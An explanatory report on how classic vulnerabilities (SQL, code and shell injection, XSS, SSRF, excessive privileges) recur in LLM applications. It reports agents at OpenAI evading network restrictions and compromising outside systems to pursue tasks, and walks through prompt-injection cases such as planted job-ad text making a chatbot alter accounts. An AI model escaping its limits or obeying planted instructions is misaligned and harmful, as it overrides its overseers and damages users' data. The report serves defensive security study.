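# Classic software vulnerabilities in applications built around language models

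## How applications are built around language models, and what counts as a classic vulnerability

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, how it continues. An application built around one is ordinary software that sends text to the model and uses the reply. It may show the reply to a user, run it as a database query, or open a web page the reply links to. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and tools that answer questions about a company's documents all work this way.

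Most of such an application is ordinary software, so it can have ordinary security flaws, several of which web developers have known about since around 2000. The model adds a component whose output strangers can influence, and the program may act on that output with real authority. The old remedies should work for the old flaws, but any that come from the model's behaviour may need controls that web developers never had to build.

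### From question to answer

The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the program sends to the model with every request. It states what the application is for and what the model should avoid. The program then adds what the user typed. Many applications also search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and include them in the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

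All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that language models read and write. Developers label the parts, and training teaches models to give the system prompt more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing in the model's design prevents a sentence in a retrieved document from affecting it as an instruction would. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains that a model does not distinguish internally between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The agency therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully stop prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is "indirect" when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

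A model by itself can only produce text. It affects other systems through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as "search the mailbox" or "fetch this page", and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the token sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. An application in which a model chooses and makes tool calls over several steps is an agent. An agent may make a dozen calls before the user sees anything, and any of them can bring in text from a new source. At the end, the program displays the model's answer, usually as a web page with headings, links and images.

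Developers once wrote the connection to each tool by hand, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data through small servers. Some servers run on the user's machine and give access to its files, while others run on the internet and provide hosted tools and data. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), defines three parts: a host, which is the application the user sees; a client, which handles the host's side of the connection; and the server. Each server declares what it offers, and either the user or the model can trigger an action. Every server an application connects to is another source of text for the model, and often another program that holds a password or key.

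Such agents had reached ordinary consumers by late 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI's dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 tier on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists an everyday use in which a dot detects a price drop on a television the user bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts.

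Meta's rival assistant, Muse, which users give access to their accounts, spread faster. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half. Fewer people used it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks earlier, cited internal data showing that a little over 3 million people prompted the agent at least once a week.

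### An office assistant, and five places where old bugs return

Consider an assistant that a mid-sized company has built for its staff. It reads mail, searches files, queries a sales database, fetches web pages and shows its answers in a browser. An employee asks which customers complained last month and how much they usually spend. The assistant searches the employee's mail for complaints, opens two files on the shared drive, writes a query for the database, fetches the website of a customer that has changed its name, and displays a table with links.

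By the time the table appears, the token sequence contains text from the developer, the employee, the colleagues who wrote the two files, every customer who complained, and whoever edits that website. The company has no control over what the customers or the website's editors write.

Security engineers analyse a program like this by looking for sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, which are operations that become dangerous if that data reaches them unchecked. They also draw trust boundaries between parts of a system where data from one part must be checked before the other uses it. For example, there is a trust boundary between the company's network and the internet, and another between one employee's files and another employee's.

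In ordinary code, an engineer or an automated scanner can often follow data from source to sink and see where a check is missing. A model makes this much harder because any part of its input may affect any part of its output, and the output has no label showing which email or web page influenced it. The cautious approach is to treat the model's output as another source, and to trust it no more than the least trusted text the model has read.

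The assistant has five places where an old bug can return:

1. The database query. The program passes text that the model wrote to a database, which will execute whatever valid command it receives. This is the setting for SQL injection, in which an attacker's data ends up running as part of a query in SQL, the language most databases use.
2. The answer in the browser. A browser runs any script it finds in a page and loads any image the page refers to. If the assistant inserts the model's text into the page as it stands, cross-site scripting (XSS) becomes possible, meaning that an attacker's script runs in somebody else's browser.
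3. The web fetch. The assistant's server sits inside the company network and can reach machines that outsiders cannot. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to a place the attacker could not reach.
4. The identity behind a file search. If the assistant searches with its own all-seeing account when it should be using the employee's, an intern may be able to ask for the payroll and get it. Engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy: it has authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it. The result is privilege escalation.
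5. The list of permissions. The mail connection may allow sending and deleting when the task only calls for reading. This breaks the rule of least privilege, which is to give each component only the access its task needs.

All five of these vulnerabilities can exist without a language model, and engineers were fixing them in web applications long before chatbots.

### Which flaws are classic

The American non-profit MITRE runs two public lists used to identify software flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a register of individual vulnerabilities, each with a number and each in a particular product. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of the types of mistake that, according to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, help explain how those vulnerabilities arose. CWE grew out of an effort to sort more than 1,500 CVE records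 into about 290 types. Many CVE records have a severity score, usually from 0 to 10, which rates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm would follow. The score does not measure how often attackers actually exploit the flaw.

In April 2026 MITRE added view 1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, to the catalogue. A "view" is MITRE's term for a list like this one, which selects 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Four are specific to AI: recognition systems misreading altered images or sounds, model settings that produce too many errors, failure to validate a generative model's output, and prompt injection.

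The other 13 are general. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* describes them as frequent in many kinds of product that use no AI at all. Sorted by subject, they line up with the office assistant fairly well:

| Subject | General weaknesses in the view | Nearest place in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text that reaches an interpreter | Command injection, operating-system command injection, code injection, eval injection, template injection | Database query |
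| Text that reaches a page or another component | Cross-site scripting, improper encoding of output | Browser |
| Addresses, files and stored objects | SSRF, path traversal, upload of dangerous file types, deserialization of untrusted data | Web fetch |
| Authority | Missing authorization, execution with unnecessary privileges | File search and list of permissions |

These 13, together with SQL injection, give a usable definition of "classic". The view omits SQL injection, which is plainly a classic vulnerability, but includes its close relatives command injection and code injection.

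Some newer AI security terms describe older weaknesses. MITRE lists "excessive agency", a term used in AI security for agents with too much power, as another name for execution with unnecessary privileges. Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 list of top risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first and disclosure of sensitive information second.

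In a note attached to the view, MITRE says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately result from common weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. MITRE gives no count, so this is best read as the judgement of people who classify such reports for a living. MITRE also says that it is still difficult to tell AI attacks apart from the weaknesses underneath them. The view reflects this difficulty, since three of its four AI-specific weaknesses, including prompt injection, are also listed under the general heading. MITRE expects to revise the view often. It was still in place in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, released in October 2026.

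### Would the flaw remain without the model?

A catalogue entry identifies the mistake but not how much the model contributed to it. One way to tell is to imagine replacing the model with a web form where an attacker can type whatever the model would have produced. The flaw is conventional if it would remain after this change and model-mediated if it would disappear. A model-mediated flaw exists only because someone can manipulate the model into misusing its permissions.

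In *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs*, Nastaj (2024), a consultant at the security firm SecuRing, reviews reports that researchers had filed about open-source AI applications. One clear example of a conventional vulnerability is CVE-2024-1602 in LoLLMs, a chat application that can also run code. If a user uploaded a stranger's document and asked for a summary, the answer could repeat a script hidden in the document. The page displayed the answer without encoding the characters that a browser would read as code, so the browser ran the script. The script could then reach the application's code-running feature, which an attacker could use to take control of the machine.

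The same attack would work through a form instead of a model. The attacker would type the script, the page would display it unencoded, and the browser would run it. The model only carried the text from the document to the page. Nastaj recommends the standard web development fix, which is to treat the output as untrusted and encode it.

Two of Nastaj's other cases are ordinary software flaws in which the model's output played no part in the exposure. AnythingLLM had a feature for importing web links that also accepted addresses pointing to the server's own files, including secrets (CVE-2024-0440). ChuanhuChatGPT let unauthorized people read its settings file, which contained the keys to paid AI services (CVE-2024-2217).

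MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry on prompt injection, gives a simple example of the model-mediated kind. A hypothetical application asks the user for the catalogue numbers of two weaknesses, has a chatbot explain the difference, and displays the explanation. The programmer has encoded the output correctly, so no script can run. But a user can add an instruction after one of the numbers that makes the chatbot write pirate verse along with the explanation. If the application used a form instead of the chatbot, an attacker could still type pirate verse, but nothing would be wrong because the page would display it as harmless text.

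The same kind of flaw that produced harmless pirate verse could do serious harm in the office assistant. Suppose a customer's email contains text that leads the model to look up a confidential price list and send it to that customer. The search runs under the employee's own account, and the employee is allowed to open the file and send email. Every tool call is well formed and permitted, so an engineer who checked each sink for the classic mistakes would find none.

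The test sorts flaws by cause, but a model-mediated flaw can still have a conventional remedy. MITRE's suggested repair for the pirate example is ordinary input validation that accepts only text in the form of a weakness number. That works because the field has a fixed format, which an email does not. Another example in the same entry has a chatbot that reveals a secret token from its system prompt when asked. An attacker typing into a form could not reveal a secret they didn't know, so this flaw is model-mediated as well. MITRE first proposes strengthening the instruction not to reveal the token, but warns that only thorough testing and continuous monitoring could confirm that the behaviour is gone. It then suggests a redesign that keeps the token out of the prompt, which does not depend on the model's behaviour.

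Real incidents often mix the two kinds, so the test has to be applied to each link in the attack. One case that MITRE lists under prompt injection involved a framework for connecting models to other software, in which an attacker's text could make the service fetch any address the attacker chose. Steering the model with text was the model-mediated link, but the fetch was ordinary SSRF and would have been just as dangerous if the input had come through a web form.

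## Injection: how prompt injection compares with SQL injection

Injection is a flaw in which a program treats data as instructions. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces it to designs that send commands and content over a single channel, usually by joining strings, so that anyone who controls the content can imitate a command. One of the paper's earliest examples is the payphone. When a caller hung up, the phone sent the exchange a 2,600-hertz tone on the same line that carried the voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that pitch, and a caller who blew it into the handset could make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved their signals to a channel that callers' sounds could not reach.

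SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection all follow this pattern, and the most robust remedy for each is to separate commands from content. Prompt injection, named after SQL injection, also follows the pattern, but nobody has managed to apply the same remedy to it.

### A surname with an apostrophe

Suppose the office assistant's sales database also has an ordinary search page, where staff type a customer's surname. A simple program pastes the surname into a query. For a customer called Jones, the database receives this:

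```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Jones'
```

The trouble starts with a customer called O'Reilly, the name that MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry on SQL injection, uses to illustrate the problem:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Reilly'
```

Before searching, the database parses the query, which means working out its structure from the keywords and punctuation. Apostrophes mark where a piece of text begins and ends, so the parser takes the surname to be "O" and reads the rest as more SQL. The search fails with an error because the rest is not valid SQL.

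The flaw exists even though nobody has attacked the program, because characters from a surname have changed the structure of a query. An attacker would make the remainder valid SQL, and the database would run it.

The developer could strip out apostrophes, but then, as MITRE points out, the program would record the wrong name. Another option is to escape them, which means marking each one as an ordinary character. That works until someone forgets to do it in one query out of hundreds. The better repair is a parameterised query:

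```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends this text first. The database parses it and fixes the structure of the query, which will search the customers table by comparing the surname column with one value supplied later. The program then sends the surname separately, and the database compares it with the stored names as a plain string of characters. Because parsing is already finished, the database treats the apostrophe in O'Reilly as an ordinary character and an attacker's SQL as a surname that matches no customer.

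Developers can still undo the protection by writing a procedure that accepts the surname as a parameter and then pastes it into a new query string.

### Why a model has no such step

An application that asks a model to summarise O'Reilly's email also joins two strings, the developer's instructions followed by the email. But a model has no parser to run on the first string before it receives the second. It first looks up each token in a table that gives the token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, stress that there is only one table, so the word "send" gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. They compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared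 in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

The model's later layers then combine information from all the text so far. The model can summarise the email only if the email influences the result, and an instruction hidden in the email takes effect in the same way.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar. The same sentence, "Please forward this to accounts", may be an order in one email and a quotation in another.

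Developers label the parts of a prompt, and models respond to the labels, but the style of the writing can outweigh them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounded a piece of text. They used the same training passages under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. When the researchers then labelled real user messages as tool output, the classifiers still identified the text as the user's in all four models tested, with an average probability of 76% to 88%.

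In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, planted text succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as the user's and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

### Where the name came from

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate instead of translating it. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, because developers were building prompts by joining strings, just as careless programmers build SQL queries. Within days, people were using prompt injection to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot post absurd messages.

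Willison at first hoped that prompt injection could be fixed the same way, with an interface that accepts instructions and data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had such an interface and still followed instructions in the data. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architectures of the time.

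Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes another engineer's view that SQL injection comes from errors of syntax, which programmers can correct, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax. Willison also argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not enough, because somebody will find the other 1%, and that developers would have to test the defence again from scratch with every new version of a model.

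These early attackers typed their instructions themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker need not take part in the conversation, and they called this "indirect prompt injection", a term they introduced. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Even text on that page that the user could not see influenced the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The victim could now be someone who had only asked for a summary of a web page.

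MITRE added prompt injection to its catalogue in November 2024 as CWE-1427. It defines the weakness as building a prompt from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE lists the entry under command injection, so it counts prompt injection as a true form of injection.

This definition attributes the flaw to how the product constructs the prompt, which suggests that constructing it better would fix the problem. But according to the same entry, the model often cannot tell which text is malicious. The entry also rates sanitising the input as highly effective. This is true for the number field in the pirate example, but an email contains no equivalent of the apostrophe for a filter to look for.

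### The NCSC's argument

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, makes the NCSC's case that the comparison is dangerous, because it encourages web developers to expect a complete fix. The argument runs as follows:

1. Classic injection flaws have a cure because the systems involved handle data and instructions differently. A database carries out instructions and stores or compares data, and a parameterised query enforces that difference.
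2. A language model, which only predicts the next token, has no such difference to enforce.
3. Present defences look for suspicious text, train the model to put the developer's instructions first, or highlight the data. All of them lay a distinction over a technology that does not contain it.
4. Developers can therefore make attacks rarer and less damaging, but they may never eliminate prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

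David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose authority developers should limit. A language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The first two steps are sound. The move from the third to the fourth is weaker, because a distinction that training adds later might still hold every time. David C says only that there is "a good chance" it never will. Pant and colleagues go further and prove that when trusted and untrusted text share one stream, nothing inside that stream can guarantee that the two stay separate.

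One part of their proof concerns telling the two kinds of text apart. Suppose half the samples are trusted and half are not. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is then

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds lie. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, even a perfect method gets 5% of samples wrong. For embeddings some overlap is certain, because the two kinds of text share words. For the deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume it, and their measurements on one small Llama model fit the assumption.

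Training also covers only a finite number of the endless ways people can phrase or encode the same request, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the rest correctly.

That rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that every model has a weak spot that an attacker could find. The proof centres on whether a model's decisions about refusals and tool calls stay the same when someone rewords or re-encodes a request without changing its meaning. This is not quite the same as resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every command in every email, however the sender encoded it, would meet the requirement. The theorem also does not apply to systems in which separate software, outside the model, authorises each tool call.

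### Objections and replies

The main hope for avoiding the NCSC's conclusion is to train models to separate instructions from data. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues gave models one channel for instructions and another for data, and trained them to ignore instructions in the data channel. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time, but an automated search for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time against one model, down from 97%.

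Later work has done better. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by their source, which raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. *LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language for prompts and reports that models can learn the separation "reliably", based on accuracy above 83%, which a database engineer would not call reliable. Willison's point about the remaining 1% applies even more strongly here, since about one in eight of the adapted attacks on OpenAI's improved model still worked.

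A more radical approach changes the model's design. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that arrives as data. The word "send" is therefore represented by different numbers in an email than in an instruction, and nothing an attacker types can remove the rotation. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

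Pant and colleagues cite this rotation as the kind of separation that their proof calls for. Attacks still get through because the rotation only marks which text is data, and what the model does with that text depends on training. A parameterised query is stricter because the database never parses the data.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats it as an open question whether separation is attainable, and points out that agents often need to take direction from what they read. For example, when an agent consults a manual to learn how to use a service, its user wants it to follow the manual's instructions. Data can also mislead an agent without containing any instructions. If the office assistant copies a false account number from a forged invoice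 into a payment, the money goes to the wrong account even though the assistant treated the invoice only as data.

In a note to its April 2026 list of AI weaknesses, MITRE raises a different kind of objection, that the distinction between control and data is "not necessarily as deep" as the AI community thinks. Its catalogue defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. This is a fair point, since a company whose confidential price list goes to a customer is harmed whatever the cause. It also fits the NCSC's advice, which concentrates on limiting what the model can do. But engineers need to know the cause to choose a repair. If SQL injection and prompt injection can both expose the same customer table, a parameterised query will fix only the SQL injection.

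The history of SQL injection also raises doubt about how much a complete fix is worth in practice. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. Both may be right, because the ranking is based on newly recorded vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, not the share of websites that have the flaw. Fewer SQL injection vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited than the rank might suggest. The same list counts four in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection.

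The lack of a cure for prompt injection is an important difference, as the NCSC argues, even though SQL injection has a well-known cure and remains near the top of the list. SQL injection survives where developers have not applied the fix, or have applied it badly. A team that uses parameterised queries throughout can check its own code and stop worrying about the surname field, but a team that follows all the current advice on prompt injection still cannot know how its model will respond to the next email.

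The buffer overflow may be a better precedent for prompt injection than SQL injection is. In this flaw, overlong data spills into memory that controls what a program does next. Pant and colleagues estimate that mature defences took about three decades to arrive, and no single one was sufficient. For example, processors gained a feature that blocks anything stored as data from running, and attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. Together, the defences made attacks much harder. Some newer programming languages rule out the error altogether, but nobody has yet built an equivalent for prompts.

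### Hard cases for the definition

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to bypass a model's own safety rules. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Willison (2024) objected to this use of the term. His test for prompt injection, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted strings. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction based on the parties involved. A jailbreak involves the model's provider and a hostile user, while prompt injection also involves an application developer, whose instructions the attacker wants to replace.

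Injection occurs when a system takes data for instructions. When a user talks directly to a model, the message is an instruction and the model treats it as one, so this is not injection, and the fault lies in what the model agrees to do. A company's support chatbot is harder to classify because the developer's prompt and the customer's message are in the same string. The classification depends on what the developer meant the message to be. If the field should hold an order number, a model that follows an instruction entered there has an injection flaw. If the field invites any question, the customer may give instructions but may not override the developer's. Overriding them exceeds the customer's authority, which is closer to a jailbreak.

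Phishing outwardly resembles prompt injection. An employee receives an email that seems to come from the finance director and pays a false invoice. Pixel Envy's *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3* drew the parallel with social engineering soon after Willison's first posts, and Ye and colleagues' results have since strengthened it. A model that responds more to a text's style than to its label is somewhat like an employee who trusts an email because it looks official.

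An employee fooled by a phishing email is mistaken about who sent the request, but has not confused data with instructions, because acting on emailed requests is part of the job. The definition of injection would also lose its main use, which is to point towards a repair, if it were stretched to cover phishing. A company cannot give its staff separate channels for orders and information, so it limits the damage instead, perhaps by requiring a second signature on large payments. The NCSC also recommends limiting the damage for language models.

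In the last case there is no attacker. An employee asks the assistant to clear out some old test records, and the model mistakenly writes a command that deletes the live customer table. The company loses its data, but this is not injection, because nobody planted any text. The case fits another entry in MITRE's catalogue, the failure to validate a generative model's output.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a much more serious example at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards disabled, agents bypassed network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. To pursue their assigned tasks, and with no outsider directing them, they compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

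An application can still have an injection flaw when nobody is attacking it. The customer called O'Reilly meant no harm, but the query that broke on that surname had such a flaw. Suppose the assistant reads an email in which a customer has pasted an old request to cancel an order, and it cancels the customer's current order. Nobody has carried out a prompt injection, but the assistant has treated data as instructions, and an attacker could use the same flaw.

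## Model output sent to databases, interpreters and shells

Parameterised queries work only if the developer writes the command in advance. Many applications built around language models ask the model to write the whole command instead, and then run it.

A database is one kind of interpreter, a program that reads text and carries it out as instructions. Programming languages such as Python have interpreters too, and so do operating systems, where the shell runs typed commands. Five old flaws arise when a program gives untrusted text to something that can act on it:

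| Flaw | What the program does with the text | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Runs it as a database query, or as part of one | Fixed query with parameters |
| Code injection | Runs it as code in a language such as Python | Stop running it, or isolate it |
| Shell injection | Puts it into an operating-system command | Start the program directly, without a shell |
| Template injection | Treats it as a template, a text with gaps and instructions for filling them | Keep the template fixed and insert the text as a value |
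| Unsafe deserialization | Rebuilds it into working objects inside the program | Accept plain data, or only listed types of object |

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examine cases involving SQL, templates and shell commands. They conclude that the model usually passes an attacker's influence to a component that accepts whatever it receives without checking it, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. The same flaw would be serious in an application without a model, for example if a web form ran any SQL a stranger typed.

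The fix depends on why the program runs the model's output. Sometimes the developer only wanted data, such as a file name or a paragraph, but passed it unchecked to something that could execute it. The developer can fix this without removing any features. But a data-analysis assistant or a coding agent exists to run code that the model writes, so its developer can't remove the interpreter and has to limit what the code can access.

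### LangChain in 2023

LangChain is a library of ready-made parts for building applications around language models. In 2023, several of its functions answered questions by having the model write Python code and then running it. PALChain did this for mathematical problems because models often got them wrong when they answered directly. Other functions did it for questions about spreadsheets and tables.

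These functions were meant to run code, but LangChain ran it on the application's own server without checking or isolating it. Anyone who could ask the application a question could try to make it write and run different code. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists the resulting entries in the public register, CVE-2023-36095 and CVE-2023-39659, both with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

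LangChain had another flaw of the same severity in a function that loaded saved prompts from a file (CVE-2023-34541). The function evaluated part of the file as Python, so a malicious file could run code before any model was involved.

### A chatbot with full access to its database

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job-advertisement website with a LangChain chatbot for *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023). When a user asked for the five best-paid jobs in London, LangChain sent the model the question and a description of the database's tables. The model wrote a query, LangChain ran it and returned the rows, and the model turned them into an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

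When Pedro and colleagues used LangChain's standard instructions, the model wrote any query a user asked for, including ones that deleted a table or listed every user's contact details. They then added rules to the instructions about what the chatbot could read and change. They tried each attack 30 times, and the ones designed to make the model break these rules worked every time.

Pedro and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit the chatbot without using it. They hid instructions in a job advertisement, and when another user asked for job descriptions, the chatbot read the advertisement and changed the email address on somebody's account.

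Researchers repeated the attacks on seven models. GPT-4 was the most resistant, but only the most elaborate attack failed against it. Current models might refuse more often than those of 2023, but the damage was possible because of the account's permissions, which a better model does not change.

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences:

- A read-only database account blocked the attacks that changed records. It did not protect confidential data, because the permissions they used applied to whole tables.
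- A program rewrote the model's query before it ran, so that the query could see only the current user's rows.
- The application put the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so the model had no need to query for it. This becomes expensive when there is a lot of data.
- A second model inspected the query results for planted instructions.

One attack, a planted advertisement that made the chatbot tell users there were no jobs, got past the first three defenses. Permissions and query rewriting couldn't stop it because the query was legitimate and the chatbot was allowed to run it. This part of the problem is model-mediated. Only the second model caught the attack, and Pedro and colleagues warn that an attacker could fool that model too.

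### One sales question, three designs

Suppose the office assistant's sales database has three customers, O'Reilly, Jones and Khan, each with 1,000 orders stored one per row. An employee opens O'Reilly's page in the assistant and asks how much O'Reilly spent last month. The assistant has also read an email with planted text that causes the model to read or damage as much of the database as it can.

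In the simplest design, which Pedro and colleagues attacked, the model writes the query and the program runs it from an administrator account.

A more careful developer lets the model write the query but runs it from a read-only account that can see only O'Reilly's rows. The program can enforce the row restriction by rewriting the query, as Pedro and colleagues did. Some databases can enforce it themselves. PostgreSQL, which they used in their experiment, has offered this feature, called row-level security, since 2016.

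The strictest of the three designs uses queries that the developer wrote in advance. The model chooses one and fills in values:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE customer = ? AND order_date BETWEEN ? AND ?
```

Here the program fills in the customer, because the employee has O'Reilly's page open, and the model fills in the two dates.

| Design | What a fooled model could read | What it could change | Usefulness lost |
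|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | All 3,000 rows, and every other table in the database | Everything it can read | None |
| Read-only account limited to O'Reilly | O'Reilly's 1,000 rows | Nothing | Comparing customers, correcting orders |
| Fixed queries | O'Reilly's total for any period | Nothing | Comparing customers, correcting orders, and any question the developer did not foresee |

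The restricted account works only if the program decides which customer it covers. If the model chose, a fooled model could name Jones. The program must also choose the customer for the fixed query, because passing the customer as a parameter does not check whether the employee may see that customer's figures.

Even the fixed query can reveal the price of an individual order, because a fooled model could run it for one day at a time, and some days may have only one order. The developer could limit this by accepting only whole months, which would make the query slightly less flexible.

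The strictest design can answer only the questions that developers anticipated. If the employee asks which product O'Reilly reorders most often, the assistant cannot answer until a developer writes another query. A company could reasonably use fixed queries for the questions that staff ask every week and the restricted account for the rest. The administrator account is hard to justify, because even a question about all three customers needs only permission to read their orders.

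None of the designs ensures that the answer is right. A fooled model can still receive the correct total and report a different one.

### LLMSmith

Developers can restrict a database account's permissions, but Python code running on a server normally has the same access as the application, including to its files and passwords. A flaw that lets someone run code on a machine from elsewhere, called remote code execution (RCE), is usually among the most serious a program can have.

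Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith to look for such flaws in frameworks. It works backwards from the sinks:

1. It starts with functions that run text as code or as a command, such as Python's `exec` and `eval`.
2. It searches the framework's files for places that mention such a function, and analyses only those files to find what calls it.
3. It repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly.
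4. The researchers then check by hand whether a user's input can travel along the whole chain and run as code.

LLMSmith found 51 call chains in less than a minute, and 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. Following every possible path through a large framework would take far longer. An existing tool, PyCG, found 13 chains and had still produced no results for LangChain after a day. Most of the chains were short, averaging between two and six calls depending on the framework, so the flaws were not deeply hidden.

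Liu and colleagues examined 11 frameworks and found 20 vulnerabilities, including the LangChain ones. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed code to read and write files it should not have reached. An attacker could trigger 17 of them with a prompt alone. The only framework with none was Auto-GPT, which ran generated code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes.

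The researchers also tested 51 deployed applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. A model may invent a plausible result and present it as the output of code it never ran, so the researchers first asked for calculations it could not do without running code. They then tested whether the application would run operating-system commands and whether its server could contact outside machines.

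The researchers successfully attacked 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. In 14 cases they could take lasting control of the server. The proportion doesn't apply to AI applications in general, because the researchers had looked for applications likely to use the vulnerable functions. Within the sample, it makes the applications look safer than they were, because 13 were not working properly and 10 could not run code at all. The attacks succeeded on 17 of the other 28. In only two applications did the attack fail because the developer had protected the part that ran the code.

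The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications whose public source code the researchers could read, but on only 3 of the other 27. Some of the applications without public code may have had flaws that the researchers could not find from outside.

The model did little to prevent attacks. The researchers needed no special effort to run their code in seven of the 16 applications with remote code execution vulnerabilities. In another seven, the only obstacles were the model's safety training or the developer's instructions, which the researchers overcame through prompting.

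The LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks have since begun to warn developers about their code-execution functions, and companies now rent out isolated machines for running model-written code. But later advisories describe the same classes of flaw in less obvious places, often in code that passes data between a model and its tools.

### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in its own agent framework, Semantic Kernel, that let a single prompt start the calculator program on the machine running the agent. The model chose a tool and supplied parameters, as intended, and the framework passed those parameters into code. Starting the calculator was a harmless demonstration, but an attacker could have run something else. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* notes that Microsoft disclosed a second critical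 flaw and released fixes for both on the same day.

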